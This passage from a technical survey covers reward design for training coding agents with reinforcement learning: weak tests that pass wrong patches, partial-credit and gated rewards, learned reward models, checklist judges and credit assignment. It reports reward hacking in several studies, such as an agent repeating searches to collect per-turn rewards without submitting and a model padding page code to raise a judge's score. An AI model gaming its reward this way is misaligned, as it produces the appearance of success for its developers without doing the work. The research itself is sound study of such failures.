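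Fewer wrong rewards may not account for the whole gain. In the audited set, a correct patch could pass the tests for the never-solved tasks, and the model began to solve some of them during training. Zhang and colleagues could not separate the benefit of learning from these newly solved tasks from the benefit of having fewer wrong rewards.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a similar audit, in which an agent writes alternative patches and scores them with the same program that assigns the training reward. The agent may rewrite the issue but not the tests. The audit rejected 10,361 tasks that had already passed the usual validation, 9,379 of them because of their tests. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on SWE-bench Verified, although Zhang and colleagues note that each result came from a single run.

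### Finding and repairing weak tests

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for weak tests directly, because an audit of failures will not find many of them. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that were wrong but might still pass, and ran each task's tests on them. At least one wrong patch passed in 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and in 4 of 16 from R2E-Gym, a training collection, where Rajan tried only one wrong patch per task. The first round of patches exposed 9 of the 14 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and two more rounds, which used the earlier failures as hints, exposed the other 5, so more attempts would probably expose more tasks.

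These are small samples, and the 49 tasks came from only two projects. They show that weak tests exist, but not how often ordinary attempts benefit from them. Rajan tried to estimate this from the public results of 134 systems. After an adjustment for human ratings of difficulty, the systems' average solve rate was 14 percentage points higher on the 14 tasks with weak tests than on the other 35. The confidence interval is narrow, from 12 to 16 points, but it doesn't rule out that the tasks with weak tests happen to be easier in a way the ratings miss. Because all 134 systems attempted the same 49 tasks, nearly every system would then show the same gap.

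Rajan tried to repair 11 tasks with low quality scores by having a model write more tests, and used a second language-model step to judge whether each new test would catch the wrong patch. The judge approved the repairs for 10 of the 11 tasks. Rajan then ran eight of the approved tests. Only one worked as intended, and six failed on the reference patch. One of those six checked that a Django function decodes HTML symbols, but the function is meant to encode them. Adding such a test to the suite would have removed an occasional false positive but given every correct patch a reward of 0.

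Rajan therefore first ran every new test on the reference patch and discarded any that failed. This eliminated 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (62%). With retries, the procedure repaired 9 of the 11 tasks, compared with an estimated 3 without them. The check on the reference patch takes little compute and is clearly necessary, but a new test can pass it and still reject other correct patches. The judge's opinion was also still the only evidence that the surviving tests would catch the wrong patches.

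Rajan did not test whether repaired tests train better models. Zhang (2026) did, on a small scale, in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a study separate from the SWE-Gym audit. Zhang used MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of them, with rewards from either the original tests or about a hundred generated tests per exercise. Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning tolerates random errors in up to 15% of rewards because they average out over many attempts. But a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so there was reason to expect its errors to do more damage.

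After 400 steps, the model trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.2 percentage points higher than the one trained with the original tests on exercises outside the training set, and the study's statistical bound put the gap below 0.75 points. Of the 2,821 false positives that the original tests rewarded, about 48% were real bugs, and the rest included disputable cases and faults in the generated tests. However, the share of false positives did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Training seems to have preserved these mistakes without adding to them. This may not hold for a stronger model on longer tasks, which has more room to discover what the tests miss.

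Zhang, Xu and colleagues got a similar result on whole repositories. They wrote 493 extra tests for 143 of their 512 audited tasks, which caught about a quarter of the false positives, and trained the model again. The average score did not change on SWE-bench Verified and rose by 1.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, well within the variation between runs. The model was barely better at passing the new tests than one that had never trained on them. A drop in false positives could not have shown up in the benchmark scores anyway, because the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches.

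## Scoring a finished attempt by more than pass or fail

A pass-or-fail reward can't rank two failures or two successes, even with perfect tests. In the duration library, the patch that repaired the parser but broke plain numbers scored no better than an empty patch. Two passing patches both score 1, even if one is a clean repair and the other leaves the code barely readable.

Pass-or-fail rewards waste many attempts. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used them to train a model on competitive programming problems, and in 60% to 70% of groups, every attempt got the same reward. A finer score would make use of these groups, but only if it ranks the attempts correctly.

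### Partial credit

The simplest score finer than pass or fail is the fraction of tests that pass. But in a repository, most tests already pass before the agent starts. Suppose a task has 200 pass-to-pass tests and 2 fail-to-pass tests. An empty patch passes 200 of the 202 tests, or 99.0%. A patch that fixes the issue but breaks three existing tests passes 199, or 98.5%, so it scores lower than the empty patch. The difference is tiny, but GRPO magnifies it by dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a group with this patch and three empty ones, each empty patch would get an advantage of +0.58 and the patch that fixed the issue would get −1.73.

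Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in competitive programming, where the model writes a complete program and each problem has about 100 tests. For 53% of the problems in one large collection, more than 90% of the tests were easy before training, meaning more than 80% of the model's programs passed them. If wⱼ is the weight of test j and ρⱼ is the share of a group's programs that pass it, the group's average reward is the sum of wⱼρⱼ over all tests. With equal weights, easy tests make up most of this sum. A program then beats the average mainly by passing a few more easy tests, and passing a test that most other programs fail adds little to its reward.

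Their method, VeRPO, uses these weights instead:

wⱼ = exp(−2ρⱼ) / N(ρⱼ)

The numerator is larger for tests that few programs pass. N(ρⱼ) is a smoothed count of the tests with a similar pass rate, so a hundred equally easy tests together count about as much as one.

The density term matters because difficulty weights alone can't offset large numbers of easy tests. In one of their examples, a problem has 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and 10 hard ones, which 20% pass. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. With difficulty weights alone, A scores higher, at 13.5 to B's 10.85. With the full formula, B scores higher, at 0.41 to A's 0.135. It's debatable whether B is the better program, since it fails half of the easy tests.

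The formula also gives sensible results for the repository task above. The table shows four invented attempts, two of which change nothing.

| Attempt | Pass or fail | Fraction of tests | VeRPO weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the issue | 1 | 0.990 + 0.010 = 1.000 | 0.73 |
| Fixes the issue but breaks three existing tests | 0 | 0.985 | 0.50 |
| Changes nothing (two attempts) | 0 | 0.990 | 0.36 |

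The partly successful attempt now ranks above the empty patches. The three broken tests have a different pass rate from the other 197, so they form a separate small group, and breaking them lowers the reward by 0.22. But if no attempt in a group of attempts passes either fail-to-pass test, the rewards depend only on which existing tests each attempt broke, and an empty patch gets the top score. Under a pass-or-fail reward, that group of attempts would have no effect on training.

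Wang and colleagues did not test VeRPO on repositories. On problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, an 8-billion-parameter model that could revise its program up to three times got these results:

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, with standard GRPO | 31.6% |
| Fraction of tests only | 29.4% |
| VeRPO weights only | 37.6% |
| Fraction of tests plus pass or fail | 35.8% |
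| VeRPO weights plus pass or fail | 40.4% |

The raw fraction did worse than pass or fail, even though it left far fewer groups without a signal. The full method gained 8.8 points over standard GRPO, but it also skips the division by the standard deviation and favours programs that succeed in fewer revisions. With these two changes but no partial credit, the model solved 34.7%, so partial credit accounts for about 5.8 points of the gain. Across all six benchmarks, the average gain over GRPO was 3.1 points with revisions and 1.3 without.

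VeRPO scores complete programs. For a repository agent, a trainer could also reward changes in test results during the attempt, as *SWE-MILE* (2026) does.

### Secondary rewards behind a gate

A trainer may also want to reward things that tests don't measure, such as valid commands or clear reasoning, which are often much easier to produce than a passing patch. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, showed what can happen when a trainer adds these rewards directly to the outcome reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on repository tasks with a limit of 15 turns. The outcome reward was 10 for a passing patch, 0 for a failing one, −1 for an empty one and −2 if the agent never submitted. Each turn could add up to 0.4 for a well-formed command that ran successfully with a preferred tool.

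With these numbers, an agent that searches files for 15 turns and never submits can earn a reward of 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4. An agent that submits a failing patch on its fifth turn gets at most 2. During training, the model learned to repeat a text-search command until it ran out of turns. Its total reward kept rising, while the share of attempts that ended in a submission fell from 47.6% to 1.4%.

Their remedy, gated reward accumulation (G-RA), counts the secondary rewards only if the outcome reaches a threshold. In the main version, the agent must submit a non-empty patch. The 15-turn search would then get −2. With this gate, the share of attempts that ended in a submission rose to 93.8% after 75 training steps.

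However, the model still solved only 0.2% of SWE-bench Verified. It changed the code before submitting in only 22.4% of attempts, up from 19.6% before reinforcement learning, so most of the extra submissions were empty patches. The outcome reward already encourages these by giving −1 for an empty patch and −2 for not submitting. The gate prevented the collapse, but this experiment doesn't show that the secondary rewards helped the model repair code.

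Choosing the threshold involves a trade-off. Without a gate, training collapsed again. When Sun and colleagues required a passing patch, training was stable, but the share of attempts that ended in a submission rose more slowly than when they required only a submission. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a gate that requires full success adds information only about successful attempts, so it can't help a model that almost never succeeds.

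If a model already succeeds sometimes, a good way to rank its successes is to score other qualities only when the code passes the tests. Masud and colleagues describe a method called Posterior-GRPO that does this with the quality of the model's reasoning. A failed attempt with good reasoning therefore can't outscore a working program.

### Reward models that read the attempt

A reward model doesn't need to run patches to score them, so it can give different scores to patches with identical test results. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained one that reads the whole attempt, including the task, every command and its output, and the final patch. The model then outputs YES or NO to indicate whether the agent resolved the request. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

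Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM on about 100,000 attempts by several models, labelling each attempt with its task's fail-to-pass tests. SWE-RM therefore learns to predict test results and can also learn the tests' systematic errors. The researchers removed tasks that no attempt had solved, but the SWE-Gym audit found that such a filter keeps flawed tasks that a model sometimes solves. Only 12.5% of attempts fitted into 32,000 tokens, so they extended the model's context limit to 256,000.

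People usually evaluate models that score finished attempts by how well they pick the best of several patches. When SWE-RM chose among 32 attempts per issue, the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Max on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.0% to 74.6%. But this test is a poor predictor of how well a model works as a training reward. Two early versions, verifiers A and B, improved the success rate by almost the same amount when picking patches, 4.7 and 4.5 points. In reinforcement learning, the agent improved steadily with verifier A, while training with verifier B became unstable and collapsed.

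Picking a patch depends only on which attempt gets the highest score, whereas training uses all the scores. In this invented group, both verifiers would pick the same correct patch:

| Attempt | Reliable verifier: score (advantage) | Unreliable verifier: score (advantage) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patch | 0.9 (+0.4) | 0.9 (+0.2) |
| Another correct patch | 0.8 (+0.3) | 0.3 (−0.4) |
| Wrong patch | 0.2 (−0.3) | 0.8 (+0.1) |
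| Another wrong patch | 0.1 (−0.4) | 0.8 (+0.1) |

The unreliable verifier would make both wrong patches more likely and one of the correct patches less likely.

Shum and colleagues therefore also measured classification accuracy and calibration. They measured classification accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, and this was 0.095 higher for verifier A than for verifier B. Calibration is how well the scores match actual success rates. If a verifier is well calibrated, about 70% of the attempts it scores at 0.7 succeed. Verifier A's average calibration error was about a third of B's.

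They argue that misranked attempts push training in the wrong direction, and that a calibrated score gives the same average update as the true labels. The second claim is too strong, because a verifier that gave every attempt the model's overall success rate would be perfectly calibrated, but every advantage would be zero. Calibration is useful only if the verifier also separates good attempts from bad ones. The comparison of A and B can't show how much ranking and calibration each matter, because A was better at both and had also learned from a broader mixture of models and tasks.

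In the final training runs, the reward combined the test result with SWE-RM's score s, which lies between 0 and 1. The reward was 1 + s if the patch passed, s if it failed, and s − 0.5 if the agent didn't finish. A failing attempt therefore can't outscore a passing one, but SWE-RM can rank attempts with the same outcome. It can also limit the damage from an unfair test, because a correct patch that the test rejects may still score higher than a useless one.

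With the combined reward, the agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone, a difference of 15 problems. On four other benchmarks, the combined reward led by 1.5 to 2.5 points. SWE-RM alone gave faster progress at first but was less effective later. A poorly calibrated reward model led to much worse results than tests alone, 21.0% against 33.3% on the multilingual version of SWE-bench.

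A reward model that works at first can fail as the agent changes. Wang and colleagues also trained an agent with an existing reward model for code, and when the agent could revise its programs over several turns, training collapsed after about 190 steps. They attribute the collapse to programs unlike those the reward model was trained on.

### Checklists and browser tests for front-end work

Tests are less useful for web pages, because a page can run without errors and still have overlapping text or a menu that doesn't open. *The Verification Horizon* describes a language model judge that reads a finished page's source code, looks at screenshots, and scores the page against a checklist. The checklists average about 26 items, of which 38% concern functionality and the rest concern content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality.

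The Qwen Team tested the judge on 671 tasks with pages from eight models. Its ranking of the models was close to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.91 depending on which language model did the judging (1 would be the same order). But in 15,698 head-to-head comparisons, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, and the version with the higher rank correlation agreed less often. Ties may explain some of the disagreement. A ranking of models averages over hundreds of tasks, so many individual errors cancel out. They don't cancel out in group-based training, because it compares attempts at the same task.

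When the team trained the model with rewards from judges that saw only code and screenshots, the model learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer styling code and scripts. The team then built a judge that uses the page in a browser. A planning model reads the request and information about the page, and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A browser carries out the list and records what happens. The judge scores the source code and frames from the recording against the checklist.

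With this judge, the model scored higher on held-out tasks and the length of its output stayed stable. Adding code that has no visible effect no longer raises the score much. Planning every action in advance takes less compute than letting an agent explore the page, but it may miss features that appear only after an unexpected change. In a separate experiment, the team used the judge to choose the best of four pages for each request and fine-tuned a model on the chosen pages. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

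To score whole projects that an agent built from a written specification, the team tried an evaluator that inspects the code, writes its own tests and runs them. Early versions often read the code without running it. Some repaired the project's bugs before scoring it or explained away failed tests. The team measured how often the evaluator picked the best of up to four projects, as judged by the projects' original tests. Better instructions raised this rate from 57.9% to 67.4%, but adding still more rules lowered it to 59.6%.

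### Learning from users' reactions

Users know what they wanted but rarely give a score. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 conversations in which its company's senior engineers worked with a coding assistant. A language model labelled the user's reaction to each response as positive, neutral or negative, with a request to undo a change, for example, counting as negative. It had to quote the words that supported each label, and it also judged whether the reaction was fair.

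Excluding opening requests, users reacted neutrally in 76.6% of rounds, negatively in 20.0% and positively in 3.5%. The team trained a model on these labels with Span-KTO, which makes responses more likely if users reacted positively and less likely if they reacted negatively. The model learned to imitate responses that drew a neutral reaction. The trained model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model that imitated all responses regardless of reaction. On an internal benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%.

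Reactions are a biased record of quality. Satisfied users usually move on to the next request, so the data contain almost six complaints for every positive reaction. The labelling model was also told to choose neutral when in doubt, which hides mild approval. Users react only to what they notice, so a response with a hidden bug may look neutral until the bug causes trouble much later. Senior engineers at one company may also care about different things from beginners or people who can't read the code.

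The team considers user reactions fairly hard to exploit, because people judge whether the work was useful. But Span-KTO learns from a fixed record of past conversations, so the model couldn't try responses that please users without doing the work. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well user reactions would resist exploitation as a live reward. The team also decided against training a reward model on these reactions, because a stronger agent could exploit differences between the reward model's scores and what users want.

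### Cost, coverage and resistance to exploitation

*The Verification Horizon* proposes three criteria for a reward. Scalability is whether producing the reward takes few enough resources for large training runs. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intent it covers. Robustness is whether it stays accurate on unusual attempts and as an agent trains to maximise it.

| Reward | Cost | Coverage of intent | Resistance to exploitation |
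|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted tests (VeRPO) | 0.1 seconds more per training step | Only what the tests check | Has the same gaps as the tests |
| Gated rewards (G-RA) | Little beyond the tests | Tests plus simple rules about commands | Depends on the threshold |
| Reward model (SWE-RM) | One reading of up to 256,000 tokens | Anything visible in the attempt, but learned from test results | Can fail on unfamiliar attempts |
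| Checklist with screenshots | A model call for each page | Function and appearance, but not behaviour in use | Longer code raised the score |
| Checklist with a browser | Planning, a browser session and a model call | Also covers behaviour in use | Length stayed stable in training |
| User reactions | Many real users, plus labelling | What users notice and mention | Untested as a live reward |

The team argues that tests are cheap and fairly robust but cover little of the intent, that language-model judges cover more but are easier to exploit, and that expert review is too expensive to use at scale. The results above mostly fit this pattern, but how a trainer combines rewards also matters. SWE-RM's score could rank attempts with the same test result without overriding that result. In the G-RA experiment, however, simply adding the rewards let an agent get a higher total by never submitting.

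## One final reward for a long sequence of edits

Even a careful score for a finished attempt is only one number for dozens of steps. In one training run of *SWE-MILE*, 9,600 attempts contained 455,362 turns, or about 47 each. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, cites a SWE-bench set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Working out how much each step contributed to the result is called the credit assignment problem.

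### What a single step deserves

Let V(h) be the average reward the current model would get if it continued from history h. With a pass-or-fail reward, this is its chance of passing. Let Q(h, a) be the same average once the model has taken action a. The credit of the action is the difference:

A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

If finding the faulty function raises the model's chance of passing from 37.5% to 50%, that step should get a credit of +0.125.

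This definition compares an action with the average of what the model might have done instead. Zhang's survey points out that comparing the action with something else, such as doing nothing, would give a different number, as would letting a different model finish the attempt. The history must include the full state of the computer, such as the files on disk and the running programs, because two attempts can show the same text while their files differ. Zhang constructs a case in which the text, actions and rewards aren't enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt.

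If the computer always responds to a command in the same way, the credits of an attempt's steps add up to R − V(h₀), the attempt's reward minus the chance of passing at the start. If the model solves a task 37.5% of the time, the steps of a passing attempt therefore have a total credit of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625.

### Eight attempts, three of which pass

Group comparison gives every step in an attempt the same credit instead of dividing this total among the steps. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts of about a hundred steps each, and three pass. The group's mean reward is 0.375, so each step in the passing attempts gets +0.625, and each step in the failing ones gets −0.375.

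In one passing attempt, the agent spends 25 steps rewriting an unrelated configuration loader, undoes the change, and then fixes the bug. In one failing attempt, it finds the faulty function early but later breaks another feature. The table compares the advantages with the credit the steps might deserve, using invented credit values.

| Step | Attempt | Advantage it gets | Credit it deserves |
|---|---|---|---|
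| Needless detour (25 steps) | Passes | +0.625 each | About 0 in total |
| Edit that repairs the bug | Passes | +0.625 | +0.30 |
| Correct diagnosis | Fails | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| Edit that breaks another feature | Fails | −0.375 | −0.45 |

From this group alone, the model would learn to take the detour and avoid the diagnosis. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two errors in agents that do simulated household tasks and online shopping.

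### Why this works on average, and why it is slow

Over many attempts, the errors cancel out. Suppose half of the model's attempts find the faulty function early and pass 50% of the time, while the other half don't and pass 25% of the time, so the overall pass rate is 37.5%. The step that finds the function gets an average advantage of 0.5 − 0.375 = +0.125, which is exactly the credit it should get.

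This holds in general. The average reward of attempts that take action a after history h is Q(h, a) by definition, and subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average gradient unchanged. The average update is therefore the same as if the trainer had known every step's credit. (The group mean includes the attempt's own reward, which makes the average update an eighth smaller in a group of eight but doesn't change its direction.)

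In any one attempt, however, the step that finds the function gets either +0.625 or −0.375, depending on what happens in all the other steps. The standard deviation is 0.5, four times the average credit. The trainer needs about 64 attempts that include this step for the average to be two standard errors above zero, and roughly 6,000 for a step with a tenth of the effect.

Zhang estimates that over 100 turns with a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for one action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn problem. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If the computer's responses are predictable, the credits of successive steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the reward. If 100 steps matter equally, each accounts for a hundredth of that variance, and detecting its effect takes about 100 times as many attempts. A few steps probably matter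 much more than the rest, and training should detect their effects sooner.

The averaging argument also assumes that the attempts come from the model being trained. Golubev and colleagues accidentally violated this assumption when they upgraded the software that generates attempts. The new version excluded unlikely tokens, so the model's recorded probabilities no longer matched the ones used to choose its actions. Scores improved at first, fell after 5 to 10 rounds of training, and recovered when the team restored the old sampling.

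Averaging can't help when every attempt in a group gets the same reward, because all the advantages are zero. If all eight attempts in a group fail, the model learns nothing from them, even if several contain a correct diagnosis. A direct repair gets no more credit than one with a long detour if all eight pass. At the 0.2% success rate of Sun and colleagues' model, about 98% of groups of eight contain no passing attempt, so the model gets almost no information about which patches work.

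### Complications in editing code

An edit may not show its effect until much later. For example, the agent might change a function at step 10 to return an empty value instead of raising an error, which causes a test in another module to fail at step 70.

Some correct changes have to break the code first. For example, renaming a function's parameter breaks its callers until the agent updates them. Other breakages are mistakes that the agent later repairs, and the final test result is the same in both cases.

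The work can also be done in several valid orders. One attempt might start by reproducing the bug and another by reading the source, so comparing step 40 of one with step 40 of the other makes little sense. It is more sensible to compare two attempts when they are in the same state, but *SWE-MILE* notes that such matches are rare in software tasks because a repository can be in so many different states.

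Trainers often discard attempts that run out of turns or context, because an unfinished attempt is weak evidence of whether the agent was making progress. But Golubev and colleagues found that many of their overlong attempts came from agents stuck in a repetitive loop. If trainers discard these attempts, the loop never gets a negative advantage and can become more common during training. Keeping them, though, gives the useful steps before the loop the same negative advantage as the loop itself.

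Attempt length also affects how much each step counts. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens within each attempt, so a token in an attempt of 100,000 tokens has half the weight of one in an attempt of 50,000. Golubev and colleagues instead averaged over all tokens in the batch, so every token has the same weight and longer attempts have more influence. Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave each attempt equal weight in *SWE-MeM* because their longest attempts often contained redundant work.

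### Summaries in the middle of an attempt

*SWE-MeM* deals with attempts that are too long for the model's context. When the context fills up, many harnesses replace old steps with a summary, and the model then works from that summary. A useful discovery at step 20 may be lost by step 60 because the summary left it out.

Gao and colleagues let the agent decide when to summarise. It calls a tool with the range of steps to replace, a summary of them, and a list of the remaining work. For training, they split each attempt at these points, so every piece begins with exactly the context the model had then. Each piece is assigned the advantage of the whole attempt.

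They then multiply each step's contribution to the update by a mask of 1 or 0. A mask of 0 means that the step has no effect on training. Four rules set the masks:

- In a passing attempt, mask a summary if it removes more than 80% or less than 20% of the text it replaces, covers too few steps, or doesn't match the steps it claims to cover.
- In a passing attempt, mask a summary that the agent made only when less than 5% of the context was left.
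- In a passing attempt, mask invalid tool calls and repetitive output.
- If an attempt overflows the context and the agent never summarised, keep only the steps at the end where little space was left and the agent still didn't summarise.

In the eight-attempt example, a careless summary in a passing attempt would get 0 instead of +0.625. If a failing attempt had overflowed, its early diagnosis would get 0 instead of −0.375, and only the steps just before the overflow would get the negative advantage. The masks correct credit only where a simple rule can detect the error, so they would not change the credit for the detour, which consists of valid commands, or for the diagnosis in an attempt that failed its tests.

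The 80% limit is also hard to reconcile with the team's supervised training set, where the average summary shortened 9,658 tokens to 1,497, a cut of about 85%.

With a context limit of 32,000 tokens, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of SWE-bench Verified before training. Supervised training with the summary tool raised this to 58.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 60.2%. A 4-billion-parameter model went from 5.2% to 41.6% and then 43.4%. Nearly all the improvement came from supervised training. Reinforcement learning added the equivalent of seven problems for the larger model and nine for the smaller one. Plain GRPO did worse than the modified version at both sizes, but the modified version also weights attempts differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much the masks alone helped.

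### What training on outcomes alone has achieved

Despite these problems, outcome rewards have produced large gains. The August 2025 study by Golubev and colleagues at Nebius AI, a cloud-computing company, is a good test because its reward gives no credit for individual steps. They started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a pool of 21,336 tasks. They removed defective tasks and those whose reference patch changed more than seven files or at least 500 lines, which left 7,249. They first fine-tuned the model on 6,548 passing attempts, leaving out turns with badly formatted commands, and then trained it with reinforcement learning in two stages on 128 GPUs.

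| Setting | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Context length | 65,000 tokens | 131,000 tokens |
| Maximum turns | 40 | 80 |
| Tasks in the training pool | 7,249 | 2,028 |
| Tasks per round | 300 | 100 |
| Attempts per task | 10 | 10 |
| Limit on a token's increase in probability | 30% | 26% |

Golubev and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. It lets a token's probability rise further than it can fall in one round, which helps keep the model from settling too early on a few habits. DAPO also penalises long attempts, and they measured length in steps instead of tokens. The penalty starts after ten steps and rises linearly to 1 at the maximum number of turns, which was 40 in stage 1. A passing attempt of 25 steps in that stage earned 0.5, and one of 40 steps earned 0, the same as a failing attempt of nine steps.

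As written, this formula also gives different rewards to failing attempts of different lengths, so a group in which every attempt fails could teach the model to fail sooner. Even so, attempts became longer in stage 2, and more of them ended in a submission.

The table shows the share of problems solved. The SWE-rebench columns are for recent tasks that the team kept out of training.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | SWE-bench Verified, any of ten attempts | SWE-rebench, May | SWE-rebench, June |
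|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After fine-tuning | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After stage 1 | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After stage 2 | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

The gain in stage 1 is the strongest evidence, because the team tested the model before and after this stage with the same context length. The share of problems solved in at least one of ten attempts also rose, so the model did more than become more consistent on problems it could already solve. Stage 2 is less convincing because it made no clear difference on SWE-rebench, and the extra 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified may come partly from testing the final model with twice the context length.

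In the same harness, the final model scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3-0324, a much larger model that scored 39.6%. Golubev and colleagues also list two other agents trained with reinforcement learning without imitating a stronger model. DeepSWE, with 32 billion parameters, went from 23.0% to 42.2%, but SkyRL-Agent, with 14 billion, gained only 3.6 points. None of these results shows how much faster the models would have learned with credit for each step. Golubev and colleagues describe spreading one advantage over thousands of tokens as noisy and inefficient.

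### Why not learn the value function?

The traditional remedy is PPO's critic, the second network that predicts V(h) during the attempt. If its predictions were correct, a step's credit would be the prediction after the step minus the prediction before it.

Since the predictions are imperfect, PPO usually blends them with the actual reward through a parameter λ. At λ = 0, the advantage is the immediate change in the prediction, so it contains little noise but all of the critic's errors. At λ = 1, it is the final reward minus the current prediction, which brings back the noise from every later step. In between, a change in the prediction n tokens later has a weight of λⁿ. With λ = 0.95, the weight after 200 tokens is about 0.00004, so for most of a 100,000-token attempt, the final reward affects the advantage only through the critic's predictions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*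 (2026) describes this decay as a known source of bias in long responses.

Running a second full-size network takes a lot of computation when models are large. *T1* (2026) describes an agent for command-line tasks whose policy and critic each have 122 billion parameters and have to take turns on the same hardware. The critic also needed a full pass through the training tasks before the policy could start learning. According to Huo and colleagues, a critic usually has to learn from scratch for each new environment.

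A critic also has to use a single result to learn how promising an attempt was at dozens of different points. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) compared a critic's predictions on mathematics problems with success rates estimated by running many continuations of partial responses. The estimated chance of success often rose or fell sharply within a response, while the critic's predictions stayed fairly flat. One likely cause is that the critic gets the same target, the final reward, at every token of a response. In a coding task, a critic with flat predictions would give about the same credit to a correct diagnosis as to a needless detour.

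*From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tested whether a critic could tell which of two actions was better in simulated household and shopping tasks. Its accuracy fell with distance from the end of the attempt and was close to chance for the earliest decisions. During training, the critic's error fell at first and then rose. *EasyPPO* (2026) reports that leaving overlong attempts out of training can distort what the critic learns.

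Some developers of coding agents still prefer a critic. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) argues that when a harness summarises or splits an attempt, the pieces start from different contexts and have no obvious common baseline. *SWE-MeM* avoids this problem by giving every piece the advantage of the whole attempt, but this treats all the pieces alike. KAT-Coder's developers also want to give the critic information that the agent doesn't have, including test outcomes and the final reward. This may make the critic's predictions more accurate, but a baseline that includes the final reward depends on the actions being evaluated, so it can bias the gradient.

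*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) found no overall winner between PPO and GRPO. PPO generally did better with small batches, while GRPO matched or beat it with large ones. The choice depends mainly on how much compute an attempt takes compared with a model update. Attempts at repository tasks take a lot of compute, which favours PPO and its critic. But they are also long, and a critic's estimates for early steps seem to be least reliable in long attempts.

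## Crediting steps by running the tests along the way

A critic has to guess an unfinished attempt's chance of success from its text. For code, a trainer can measure some of the attempt's progress directly by running the tests after each edit. The trainer then has to turn the results into rewards, and the agent may learn to collect those rewards instead of finishing the task.

### Rewarding changes in a score

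Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide learning. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. In lecture slides on their paper, Klassen (2016) gives an example of extra rewards that change it, using a bicycle that loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 at the goal. If the trainer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back together earn 3 − 2 = 1 point, so riding back and forth forever earns more than arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) reported a real case in which they rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

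The solution is to give every state s a score Φ(s), its potential, and to reward the agent for changes in this score:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after an action, and γ is a discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the extra reward is the change in potential. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 3 and a step back loses 3, so going back and forth gains nothing from the shaping and still loses 2 points. Ng and colleagues proved that extra rewards of this form preserve the best policy for any choice of potential. They also proved that any other change, except rescaling all the rewards, can make a worse policy look best in some problems.

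For attempts that end, the reason is easy to see. With γ = 1, the potentials in the middle of an attempt cancel when we add up the changes:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

All attempts at a task start from the same state, so Φ(s₀) doesn't affect how they compare, but the final potential Φ(sₙ) can. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two places to stop. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. If the starting potential is 0, the totals are 110 and 1,000, so the agent learns to go to the place with no reward. To keep the guarantee, the trainer must set the potential to 0 wherever an attempt ends. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the same result for systems that control language-model agents, under the same condition.

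Shaping that meets this condition doesn't change a step's credit. As Klassen shows, it lowers both Q and V from the previous section by Φ, so their difference stays the same. But it can deliver the reward earlier. If the potential equals V, the chance of passing, and the computer responds predictably, each step's reward equals its credit. A useful potential is therefore an estimate of V, which is also what a critic is trained to estimate.

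### File and test potentials

In September 2026, *SWE-MILE* introduced a method that computes a two-part potential from the agent's tool calls and the test results, without a critic or a judging model.

The file potential measures whether the agent has found the relevant files, which are usually those that the reference patch changes. A file scores 0 at first, 0.2 once its path appears in search results and 1 once the agent has seen some of its contents. The potential is the average score over all relevant files. Each file keeps its highest score, so reading it again adds nothing. Failed commands don't count. The harness has separate tools for searching, reading and editing, which makes these events easy to detect. It also analyses shell commands in case the agent reads files that way.

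The test potential measures how close the repository is to passing. Let p be the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, and b the share of pass-to-pass tests that now fail:
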